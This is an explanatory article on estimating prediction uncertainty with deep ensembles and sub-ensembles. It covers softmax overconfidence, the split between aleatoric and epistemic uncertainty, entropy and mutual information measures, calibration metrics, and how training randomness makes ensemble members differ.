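# Sub-ensembles and architectural diversity as sources of uncertainty estimates in deep learning

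## What a network's uncertainty is and how an ensemble estimates it

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible class. People who act on the output usually also want to know how far to trust it. A doctor, for example, might accept a confident reading of a scan but recheck a doubtful one. Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that tries to quantify that doubt. One simple approach is to train several networks, the members of an ensemble, on the same task and measure how much their answers differ. Members differ when the training data doesn't determine the answer and it depends instead on chance variation in training, so when they agree, the data probably did determine it.

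An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as a single network. Much of the research is therefore about how little of a network one can duplicate, and which kinds of difference between the copies are worth the extra computation.

### Why one network's confidence is not enough

A classifier's last layer computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities:

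$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r}}$$

Softmax probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so the network cannot assign any probability to "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, and a difference of 6 gives it 0.998. The formula does not include how close the input is to the training data.

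Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's softmax confidence tends to 1 as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. ReLU units pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As the input is scaled up, it moves outward along a ray and, after finitely many crossings, enters a region it never leaves. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, and the one with the highest rate exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, which drives the confidence towards 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical rates in a region, which is almost always true of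 a normally trained network. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by a constant, only slows the approach to 1.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but the same paper's experiments suggest that the problem still occurs with them. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, and 0.825 on smoothed random noise. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar inputs, so it is somewhat useful for detecting them, but a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the real test images also accepted 82% of the noise. Training the network to give all classes equal probabilities on noise lowered its confidence on noise to 0.100, the minimum possible with ten classes. Its confidence on CIFAR-100,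 a set of similar photographs from other classes, barely changed (0.764 before, 0.761 after).

One can also change the architecture. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably built extra class rules out arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. In an ensemble of ReLU networks, each member's confidence still approaches 100% along almost every ray, but training does not force all members to predict the same class. The average confidence drops where they predict different classes, though where they all predict the same one, the ensemble is as overconfident as a single network.

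### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Suppose an observer is asked for the chance that a bent coin lands heads. Before the first toss, the observer is unsure of the result both because the coin's bias is unknown and because each toss is random. After ten thousand tosses, the observer may know that the coin lands heads 51% of the time but still cannot predict the next toss. Uncertainty about the bias is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. The remaining uncertainty about the next toss is aleatoric, from the Latin *alea*, for dice, and more tosses of the same kind do not remove it.

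The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the aleatoric part would become epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features of each case can reduce uncertainty that no amount of extra data would reduce.

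The choice of model class has the same effect, and this matters more for ensembles. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. No amount of data removes the leftover error, so one school of thought counts it as aleatoric. Another school does not, because a curved model would remove it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore describe the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. If an ensemble consists of five straight lines fitted to plenty of curved data, the lines will agree closely, and their agreement does not reveal that a better kind of model exists.

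Even with the model class fixed, researchers do not agree on what epistemic uncertainty is. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner that has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain. Ensemble methods mostly use the disagreement definition. Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. The same paper cites a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The distinction still helps in deciding whether to respond to an error by collecting more data or accepting the noise, but a number labelled "epistemic" should be treated with some caution.

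### The deep ensemble

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) sets out the method that most later work either copies or tries to make more efficient. For classification, the method works as follows.

1. Choose one architecture and a loss that rewards honest probabilities, such as the usual cross-entropy loss.
2. Make $M$ copies and give each its own random starting weights. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
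3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order. The copies never interact, so all the runs can go in parallel.
4. For a new input $x$, run all $M$ networks and average their probabilities:

$$\bar p_k(x) = \frac{p_{1,k}(x) + p_{2,k}(x) + \dots + p_{M,k}(x)}{M}$$

Here $p_{m,k}(x)$ is the probability that network $m$ gives to class $k$.

The original recipe can also include adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples that are slightly perturbed to raise the loss. This helped on some datasets and mattered less as the ensemble grew. Bagging, a more traditional way to make members differ, trains each one on a random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and in these experiments bagging made the results worse.

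The average alone does not show why an ensemble is uncertain. Five members that each give "cat" a probability of 0.6 have the same average as five that give it 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05. The first group's outputs all indicate that the picture is ambiguous, while most of the second group's are nearly certain but contradict each other. Telling these cases apart requires keeping each member's output.

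Those outputs also have to be probabilities. The forum post *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* illustrates why with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. If the members learn only to predict the more likely side, they all predict heads. Because they agree perfectly, the ensemble's estimated uncertainty is zero, even though the two outcomes are almost equally likely.

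In regression, where the target is a number such as a house price, each member therefore returns a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, the variance being its estimate of the noise. The training loss for one example is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\log \sigma_m^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu_m(x))^2}{2\sigma_m^2(x)}$$

A member that claims a small variance pays heavily when it misses, and one that claims a large variance pays through the logarithm. The ensemble's mean $\mu_*$ is the average of the members' means, and its variance is

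$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\sigma_m^2(x) + \mu_m^2(x)\right) - \mu_*^2(x)$$

which equals the average claimed noise plus the spread of the means. Three members that predict 10, 12 and 14, each with variance 1, give a mean of 12 and a variance of about 3.7, of which 2.7 comes from disagreement.

An ensemble of $M$ networks requires $M$ times the training computation, $M$ times the parameter storage and $M$ forward passes for every prediction. The benefit of adding networks shrinks quickly. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten.

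They also tested inputs from unknown classes by giving images of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits. The averaged probabilities spread out more as the ensemble grew, as they should for unknown classes. Members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Agreement is evidence that the members learned the same thing, but what they learned can be wrong.

### What counts as a reliable estimate

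Nobody can look up the true uncertainty of a prediction, so researchers judge the estimates indirectly, and they have several ways to do it.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. A probability of 0.5 on the true answer adds 0.69 to the sum being averaged, while a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the ideal answer, which puts 1 on the true class and 0 elsewhere. It is bounded, so one very bad prediction cannot dominate it. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Both also improve when a model becomes more accurate. In the ImageNet test, NLL fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with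 five, but the error rate fell too, so better uncertainty estimates don't explain the whole drop.

Calibration is narrower. A model is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts predictions into $B$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the $n$ predictions:

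$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

The details of how calibration error is calculated matter. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) compared eight correction techniques under 32 versions of calibration error, and the rankings of the same predictions differed greatly between versions.

Researchers usually use AUROC to measure how well an uncertainty score detects inputs unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Selective prediction tests the decision that many users face. The model declines to answer when its uncertainty passes a threshold, and researchers plot the error rate on the cases it answers against the share of cases it answers. With a good score, the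 cases the model declines are the ones it would get wrong. Some papers also summarise selective prediction with an AUROC, using wrong answers in place of OOD inputs, so it is worth checking which AUROC a paper reports.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every input has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Conversely, halving every confidence score in a well-calibrated model ruins its calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. For the same reason, repairing calibration after training does little for selective prediction. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that a correction that preserves the order of the confidence scores does not change the ranking error.

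Real models show the same pattern. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that good calibration did not guarantee a good ranking of errors. Song, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*, compared a plain classifier with more elaborate designs. After temperature scaling, the plain one met their NLL criterion on both datasets and had a favourable error ranking. It passed the OOD check on lung images but failed the one on fetal images. In the regression tests of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the ensemble had a better NLL than a rival method on the yacht dataset (1.18 against 1.55) but a larger typical error (1.58 against 1.11).

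*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that, across 25 clinical conditions, selective prediction tended to be worse where calibration on the positive cases was worse. This correlation between conditions is not enough to infer one measure from the other. A claim that an ensemble gives "better uncertainty" means little unless it specifies which measure improved and on what data.

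### What can be separate, and what makes it differ

Ensembles differ in how much of the network their members share. In a deep ensemble, each member is a complete, separate network. In a sub-ensemble, the members share the early layers, called the trunk, and each has its own later layers, called a head. The head can be half the network or only the output layer. An implicit ensemble shares even more, getting its members by masking or slightly changing parts of one network. (Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used "implicit" more broadly, for any members that share parameters, including several heads on one trunk.) Sharing saves computation, but if the trunk turns an image of a house number into the features of a truck, every head receives those same features.

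The designer must also choose what makes the separate parts differ. A homogeneous ensemble varies only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. A heterogeneous ensemble mixes architectures or training procedures. *Ensemble deep learning* (2021) distinguishes the two by whether members come from the same family of models, and one of its examples combines a deep network with boosted decision trees and logistic regression to predict loan defaults. The designer can also add a term to the loss that rewards members for disagreeing.

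These sources of difference relate to different kinds of epistemic uncertainty. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) divide it into uncertainty about which family of models to use, uncertainty about the parameters learned within a family, and the mismatch between training data and later inputs. They list deep ensembles, which they describe as ensembles of different architectures, as a way to estimate the first kind. The standard recipe, however, uses a single architecture, so its five members can differ in their parameters but will share any error that the architecture causes.

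## Turning disagreement into a number

An ensemble returns one set of probabilities per member, but ranking inputs by uncertainty requires a single number for each input. The usual approach splits the ensemble's total uncertainty into the part present in each member's own predictions and the part that comes from differences between members.

Two ensembles, each with two members that predict probabilities for two classes, illustrate the split. In the agreeing pair, both members predict (0.5, 0.5). In the opposed pair, one member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both pairs.

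### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. The standard measure of an ensemble's total uncertainty is the entropy of its averaged prediction $\bar p$. Since $\bar p_k$ is the mean of the members' probabilities $p_{m,k}$,

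$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{m,k} \ln \bar p_k$$

Adding and subtracting $\ln p_{m,k}$ inside the sum splits this into two terms:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{m,k} \ln \frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}$$

The first term is the average entropy of the members, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. In the second term, the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of member $m$ from the average, written $D_{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its mean over the members is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

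The second term is also a mutual information. Suppose we pick a member at random and then draw a label from that member's probabilities. The mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing which member was picked. If all members give the same probabilities, knowing the member does not reduce the uncertainty.

Both pairs have a total entropy of 0.693. In the agreeing pair, each member also has an entropy of 0.693, so the mutual information is 0. In the opposed pair, each member has an entropy of only 0.325, which leaves 0.368 for the mutual information. (These figures use natural logarithms. Papers that use base 2 report them in bits, and 0.693 becomes 1.)

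### The variance version

In regression, variance takes the place of entropy. A deep ensemble's variance is the average of its members' variances, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty, plus the variance of their means, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. Two members that both predict 10 with variance 2 have the same total variance as two that predict 9 and 11, each with variance 1, but the epistemic part is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

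*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that mutual information responds to the whole shape of the members' distributions, so it can detect disagreement that variance misses. Suppose one member predicts a bell curve centred on 10, and another predicts two narrow peaks near 9 and 11. The two distributions can have the same mean and variance, which makes the epistemic variance zero even though the members disagree about whether 10 is likely.

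A variance version also exists for classification. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, replace entropy with $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, the chance that two labels drawn independently from $p$ will differ. Then

$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{Var}_m(p_{m,k})$$

Both pairs have a total uncertainty of 0.5. The variance across members is 0 for the agreeing pair and 0.32 for the opposed pair, whose members' own uncertainty averages 0.18.

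*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) derives the entropy and variance measures of disagreement from a single identity for proper scoring rules. The logarithmic loss gives mutual information and the Brier score gives variance, so choosing between the two measures means choosing a loss. The full decomposition also has a term for the gap between the predictions and reality. Computing that term requires the true probabilities, so no formula applied to the members' outputs alone can detect an error that all the members share.

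### Disagreement as the gain from averaging

Disagreement also determines how much an ensemble gains by averaging. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the separate losses, a property that mathematicians call Jensen's inequality. NLL and the Brier score are both convex in the predicted probabilities. The difference, which is never negative, is the Jensen gap:

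$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell(p_m, y) - \ell(\bar p, y) \;\ge\; 0$$

Suppose the true label is the first class. The opposed pair's members have Brier scores of 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. Their averaged prediction scores 0.50, an improvement of 0.32, which is also the variance across members. The improvement equals the variance for any ensemble and any label, so we can calculate it without knowing the true label.

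NLL behaves differently. The members' losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204, and the ensemble's loss is 0.693. The gap of 0.511 is larger than the mutual information of 0.368. In general, the gap also depends on the label. If one member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.5, 0.5), the ensemble's NLL is lower than the members' average by 0.043 when the first class is correct and by 0.294 when the second is.

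Jensen's inequality guarantees that the ensemble's loss is no higher than its members' average loss, but the best member may still do better. In the opposed pair, the member that favours the right class has an NLL of 0.105, far below the ensemble's 0.693. The guarantee does not hold for accuracy, which is not a convex loss. If three members are each right 40% of the time on a two-class task and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right only 35.2% of the time.

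### Bias, variance and diversity

The Jensen gap describes one trained ensemble. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, ask what happens on average if the whole ensemble is trained repeatedly on fresh data. For many common losses they prove that

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}$$

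Each member has a central prediction, the one closest on average to the results of its repeated training runs. Bias is the loss of that central prediction relative to the best possible prediction, and variance is how far individual runs fall from it. Diversity is how far the members fall from the ensemble's combined prediction. For squared loss and a fixed target $y$, with noise included in the bias term,

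$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar q - y)^2\big] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mathring q_m - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathbb{E}\big[(q_m - \mathring q_m)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(q_m - \bar q)^2\Big]$$

where $q_m$ is a member's prediction, $\mathring q_m$ its central prediction and $\bar q$ the ensemble's average.

For cross-entropy, the NLL used as a training loss, the distances become KL divergences. The formula also requires the members to be combined differently, using the normalised geometric mean. To compute it, one multiplies the members' probabilities for each class, takes the $M$-th root and rescales the results to sum to one. Averaging the members' logits before the softmax gives the same answer.

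For the opposed pair, the geometric mean is (0.5, 0.5), the same as the ordinary mean. For the members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the ordinary mean is (0.7, 0.3) and the geometric mean is (0.75, 0.25). The geometric mean's NLL is 0.112 below the members' average whichever class is right, so the gain does not depend on the label. Compared with the ordinary mean, its NLL is lower if the first class is right (0.288 against 0.357) but higher if the second is (1.386 against 1.204), so neither mean is always the better prediction. Standard deep ensembles use the ordinary mean. The last term of their decomposition is still a gain, but it depends on the label, so Wood and colleagues do not call it diversity.

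Because diversity enters with a minus sign, increasing it lowers the ensemble's loss if bias and variance stay the same, but it can raise the loss if they change. Suppose two members both give (0.9, 0.1) and the first class is right, so the ensemble's NLL is 0.105. Replacing one of them with a member that gives (0.1, 0.9) raises the diversity from 0 to 0.511, but it also raises the members' average loss from 0.105 to 1.204, so the ensemble's loss rises to 0.693.

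Wood and colleagues observed both situations in their experiments. When they added more decision trees to an ensemble that predicts house prices, the average bias and variance stayed constant, so diversity accounted for the whole improvement. When they compared small and larger networks on handwritten digits, the small networks were more diverse, but the larger ones formed a better ensemble because their bias and variance were lower. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, likewise found that rewarding disagreement during training harmed ensembles of large networks.

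The decomposition also shows how using different architectures might help. Members of a homogeneous ensemble have the same central prediction, so combining them leaves the bias unchanged and can only reduce variance. If members have different central predictions, as they can in a heterogeneous ensemble, the ensemble's bias is lower than their average bias. Both results assume that the members are combined using the rule that matches the loss.

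### Objections to mutual information

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and argue that mutual information lacks several of them. Their main example is, in effect, complete ignorance about a coin, which can be represented by a very large ensemble whose probabilities of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Epistemic uncertainty should then be at its maximum, but the entropy decomposition classes only 28% of the total, or 0.193, as epistemic and the rest as aleatoric. The opposed pair scores higher, at 0.368. An ensemble in which half the members give heads a probability of 1 and half give it a probability of 0 reaches the maximum of 0.693, even though it excludes every bias in between. They conclude that mutual information is "more a measure of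 divergence or conflict than of ignorance".

Mutual information also changes when the same disagreement moves to a different part of the scale. Two members that give a class probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020. For 0.75 and 0.95 it is 0.042, although the members are equally far apart. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses an approximation that explains the difference:

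$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\mathrm{Var}_m(p_{m,k})}{\bar p_k}$$

Dividing the variance by the mean probability gives extra weight to disagreement about unlikely classes. The same variance counts fifty times as much for a class with a mean probability of 0.01 as for one with 0.5. The extra weight can be useful if the unlikely class is a dangerous disease, but it makes scores harder to compare between inputs.

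The aleatoric estimate can also be misleading, because it comes from members that may have learned very little. When Wimmer and colleagues trained ten-member deep ensembles on growing shares of CIFAR-10, the estimate started high and fell as the data increased, although the noise in the images stayed the same. They also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total. If total and epistemic uncertainty are both at the same maximum before training, the aleatoric part must be zero, even when the outcome is random, as with a coin toss.

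Mutual information cannot fall when the members' predictions spread out around an unchanged average, although one of their objections is that it can. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the members' average entropy. The first term does not change, and because entropy is concave, the second falls or stays the same. In the paper's example, the average also changes, from 0.7 to 0.5.

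Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends mutual information as a measure of how much more data could reduce the uncertainty of a prediction. By that measure, 28% is right for the unknown coin, because someone who learned the coin's exact bias would still have, on average, 72% of the original uncertainty about the next toss. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) adds that, under standard statistical assumptions, mutual information shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, as epistemic uncertainty should. Kirsch's defence is compatible with the coin objection, because mutual information can measure the removable uncertainty about the next label and still be a poor measure of how little the model knows about the probabilities themselves. Kirsch's interpretation also requires training to respond to new data roughly as Bayes'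 rule would.

Others change the measure. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes computing uncertainty separately for each class. In the variance form, the epistemic part for a class is the variance of the members' probabilities for it, and summing over classes gives 0.32 for the opposed pair. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this form on the grounds that it avoids the violations Wimmer and colleagues reported. The variance form does remove the dependence on location, since 0.4 and 0.6 now score the same as 0.75 and 0.95, but it does not fix the coin example. Complete ignorance has a summed variance of 0.167, while the ensemble split between certain heads and certain tails has 0.5.

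### Comparing members in pairs

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, trace the trouble to the average. Mutual information compares each member with $\bar p$, as if the averaged prediction were the truth, but perhaps no plausible model makes that prediction. In the opposed pair, neither member gives (0.5, 0.5). They propose comparing the members with each other instead:

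$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} D_{KL}(p_i \,\|\, p_j) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D_{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D_{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p_m)$$

The first term on the right is mutual information, and the second is the reverse mutual information, in which the average and the member are swapped. For the opposed pair, the sum is 0.368 + 0.511 = 0.879. The 0.511 is also the pair's Jensen gap for NLL, because the reverse mutual information is the gain expected if the labels followed the averaged prediction. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives the same kind of sum for a broader family of divergences.

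The pairwise measure helped most in tests where the members shared nearly everything. With an ensemble of ImageNet classifiers that differed only in the last layer, it raised the AUROC for detecting unusually difficult photographs from 0.694 to 0.813, though the entropy of the averaged prediction did slightly better, at 0.819. With an ensemble of different pretrained networks, mutual information scored 0.890 and the pairwise measure 0.880.

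KL divergence has no upper limit, so one near-zero probability can dominate the score. If the opposed pair's probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.999 and 0.001, mutual information rises from 0.368 to 0.685, while the pairwise KL measure rises from 0.879 to about 3.4. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a bounded alternative that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each pair. They present it as more stable but do not claim that it detects OOD inputs better. For both pairwise measures, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the ensemble's size.

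A broader test was less favourable to the pairwise measure, and to epistemic measures generally. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, compared a family of measures on ten-member deep ensembles. For selective prediction, they averaged accuracy over rejection rates from 0 to 50%. The scores were close, at 90.23 for total entropy, 90.07 for mutual information and 89.78 for pairwise KL. Adding pairwise KL to the average member entropy gave the best score, 90.30. For OOD detection, total or aleatoric measures beat every epistemic measure on 15 of 16 dataset pairs. Epistemic measures did better at detecting moderately corrupted versions of familiar images.

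The same study also tested active learning, which uses the uncertainty score to choose the examples people label next. Epistemic measures should in theory do best here, because labelling a noisy example again teaches the model little. On handwritten digits, mutual information only matched total entropy, and the pairwise measure was among the worst. On pictures of clothing, total entropy beat all the epistemic measures. Total entropy is therefore worth testing before assuming that a measure of pure disagreement will work better.

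### The error from having few members

All these formulas treat the members as a sample of the networks that training could have produced, and five members are a small sample. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or of the number of members, whichever is smaller. With 1,000 classes, total entropy can reach 6.9, but the mutual information of five members cannot exceed 1.6.

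Small ensembles also underestimate mutual information on average. Suppose half of all training runs produce a network that gives (0.9, 0.1) and half produce one that gives (0.1, 0.9), so the true value is 0.368. The members of a two-network ensemble agree half the time, which makes the estimate 0, so the average estimate is 0.184. With five members the average is about 0.30. A jackknife correction, which recomputes the estimate with each member left out in turn, can remove part of this bias.

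Confident members cause a further distortion. Suppose four members give the first class a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.9. The average member entropy is 0.065 and the mutual information is 0.033, so the decomposition labels about two thirds of the uncertainty as aleatoric, although all of it comes from one member that differs from the rest. Christensen and colleagues find that an ensemble of $M$ members cannot produce certain combinations of average entropy and mutual information, all with an average entropy of at most $\ln 2 / M$, or 0.139 for five members. They prove the exact boundary of this impossible region for two classes and support it with simulations for more classes. When both quantities are near zero, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall in this range. In tests on networks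 with 4 to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest, while adding members raised the share.

The measured disagreement also depends on what counts as a member. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, which Kirsch uses to split the disagreement in a large ensemble into disagreement between groups of members and disagreement within them. Treating each group's average prediction as a single member removes the disagreement within groups. For example, two copies of the opposed pair, each treated as a single member, both give (0.5, 0.5), so their mutual information is 0. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and found that, as the groups grew, mutual information on photographs of house numbers collapsed and OOD detection slowly got worse.

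## Training randomness as the source of difference

The members of a standard deep ensemble differ only because of randomness in training. Each run starts from random weights, shuffles the examples before every epoch (one pass through the data), and usually augments images by flipping or cropping them at random. Some runs also use dropout, which switches off random units. Graphics processors do some sums in an order that varies between runs, which changes the rounding. Bagging also trains each member on a random resample of the data.

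### Varying one source at a time

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports separate measurements of these sources. The experiments used 14-layer image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, each about 90% accurate. For each source, Summers and Dinneen ran training 100 times with everything else fixed. This required turning off the variation in rounding, which slowed training by about 15%.

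| What varied between runs | Test images on which two networks disagree | Accuracy gained by averaging two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 10.7% | 1.82 points |
| Order of the data | 10.6% | 1.81 points |
| Augmentation | 10.7% | 1.83 points |
| Hardware rounding | 10.5% | 1.76 points |
| All of these | 10.7% | 1.82 points |
| One bit of one initial weight | 10.6% | 1.82 points |

Every source of randomness produced about the same amount of disagreement, and combining them produced no more than one alone, because training amplifies almost any difference between runs. In the one-bit test, Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. In one such pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one epoch and by more than 10 points after three, although both networks finished at about 90%. An ensemble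 whose members share their initial weights but see the data in different orders is therefore about as diverse as one whose members each start from different initial weights.

The amplification requires at least one hidden layer. In linear classifiers, which have a single best solution, the one-bit change did not alter any test prediction. The change also had a smaller effect on handwritten digits, an easy task. Two networks disagreed on 0.30% of images after the one-bit change, compared with 0.56% when all the sources varied.

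Other researchers have ranked the sources differently. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, cites two studies in which initial weights mattered more than data order and one that found the opposite. One of the two that found initial weights mattered more, by Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), used a learning rate (the size of each training step) below the best value. Jordan also repeated the one-bit test and confirmed the result, but found that it depends on the length of training. The near-equality in the table may therefore hold only for long training runs with well-chosen settings.

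Data augmentation adds randomness to training, but it also makes runs more alike. Jordan trained CIFAR-10 networks either without augmentation or with 80% of the training images removed. Both changes lowered average accuracy to 87.5%, but removing augmentation produced 3.5 times as much variance in accuracy between runs as removing the images. A large ensemble reached 91.2% without augmentation and 89.8% with the reduced data, so the more variable networks gained more from averaging.

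### Different mistakes, equal quality

The random seed affects which images a network gets wrong but has very little effect on how many, so it can make ensemble members differ without making some much worse. Jordan compared 60,000 fully trained CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their seeds. The most and least accurate were 1.4 points apart on the test images. When Jordan split the test set in half, however, the networks in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points more accurate than average on the other.

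The networks' mistakes on different images were also close to independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 22.0% would classify both correctly, and 21.8% did. Networks differed more in accuracy on unfamiliar data. Among 1,000 ImageNet networks, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same classes.

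The share of training runs that choose a label can also be used as a probability. Jordan builds on a finding by Jiang and colleagues (2021) that, among the images that 30–40% of runs label "cat", roughly 30–40% are cats. If this held exactly for every class and vote share, two networks would disagree as often as one network is wrong. The CIFAR-10 classifiers of Summers and Dinneen come close, with 10.7% disagreement and 10.0% error.

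### The loss-landscape account

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan proposed an explanation for why networks from separate training runs make such good ensemble members. The training loss forms a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Training moves downhill from a random starting point. The landscape has many low regions, and networks in different regions can fit the training data equally well but give different answers on new inputs. Separate starts lead to different regions. Methods that use less computation by training one network and sampling others around it tend to stay in the same region.

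Distance between weights is a poor test of this account, because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights a lot without changing any output. Fort and colleagues therefore also measured the share of test images on which two networks predict different labels. They divided this share by the error rate, since less accurate networks disagree more just because they make more mistakes, and plotted the result against accuracy. For example, two networks that each mislabel 10% of images and disagree on 8% score 0.8.

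"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" compared separately trained networks with copies saved at different points in one run and with networks sampled around one solution, for example by adding random noise to its weights. The saved copies and the samples often had very different weights but made similar predictions. Networks trained from different random starting weights made clearly different predictions. None of the sampling methods produced as much disagreement at the same accuracy.

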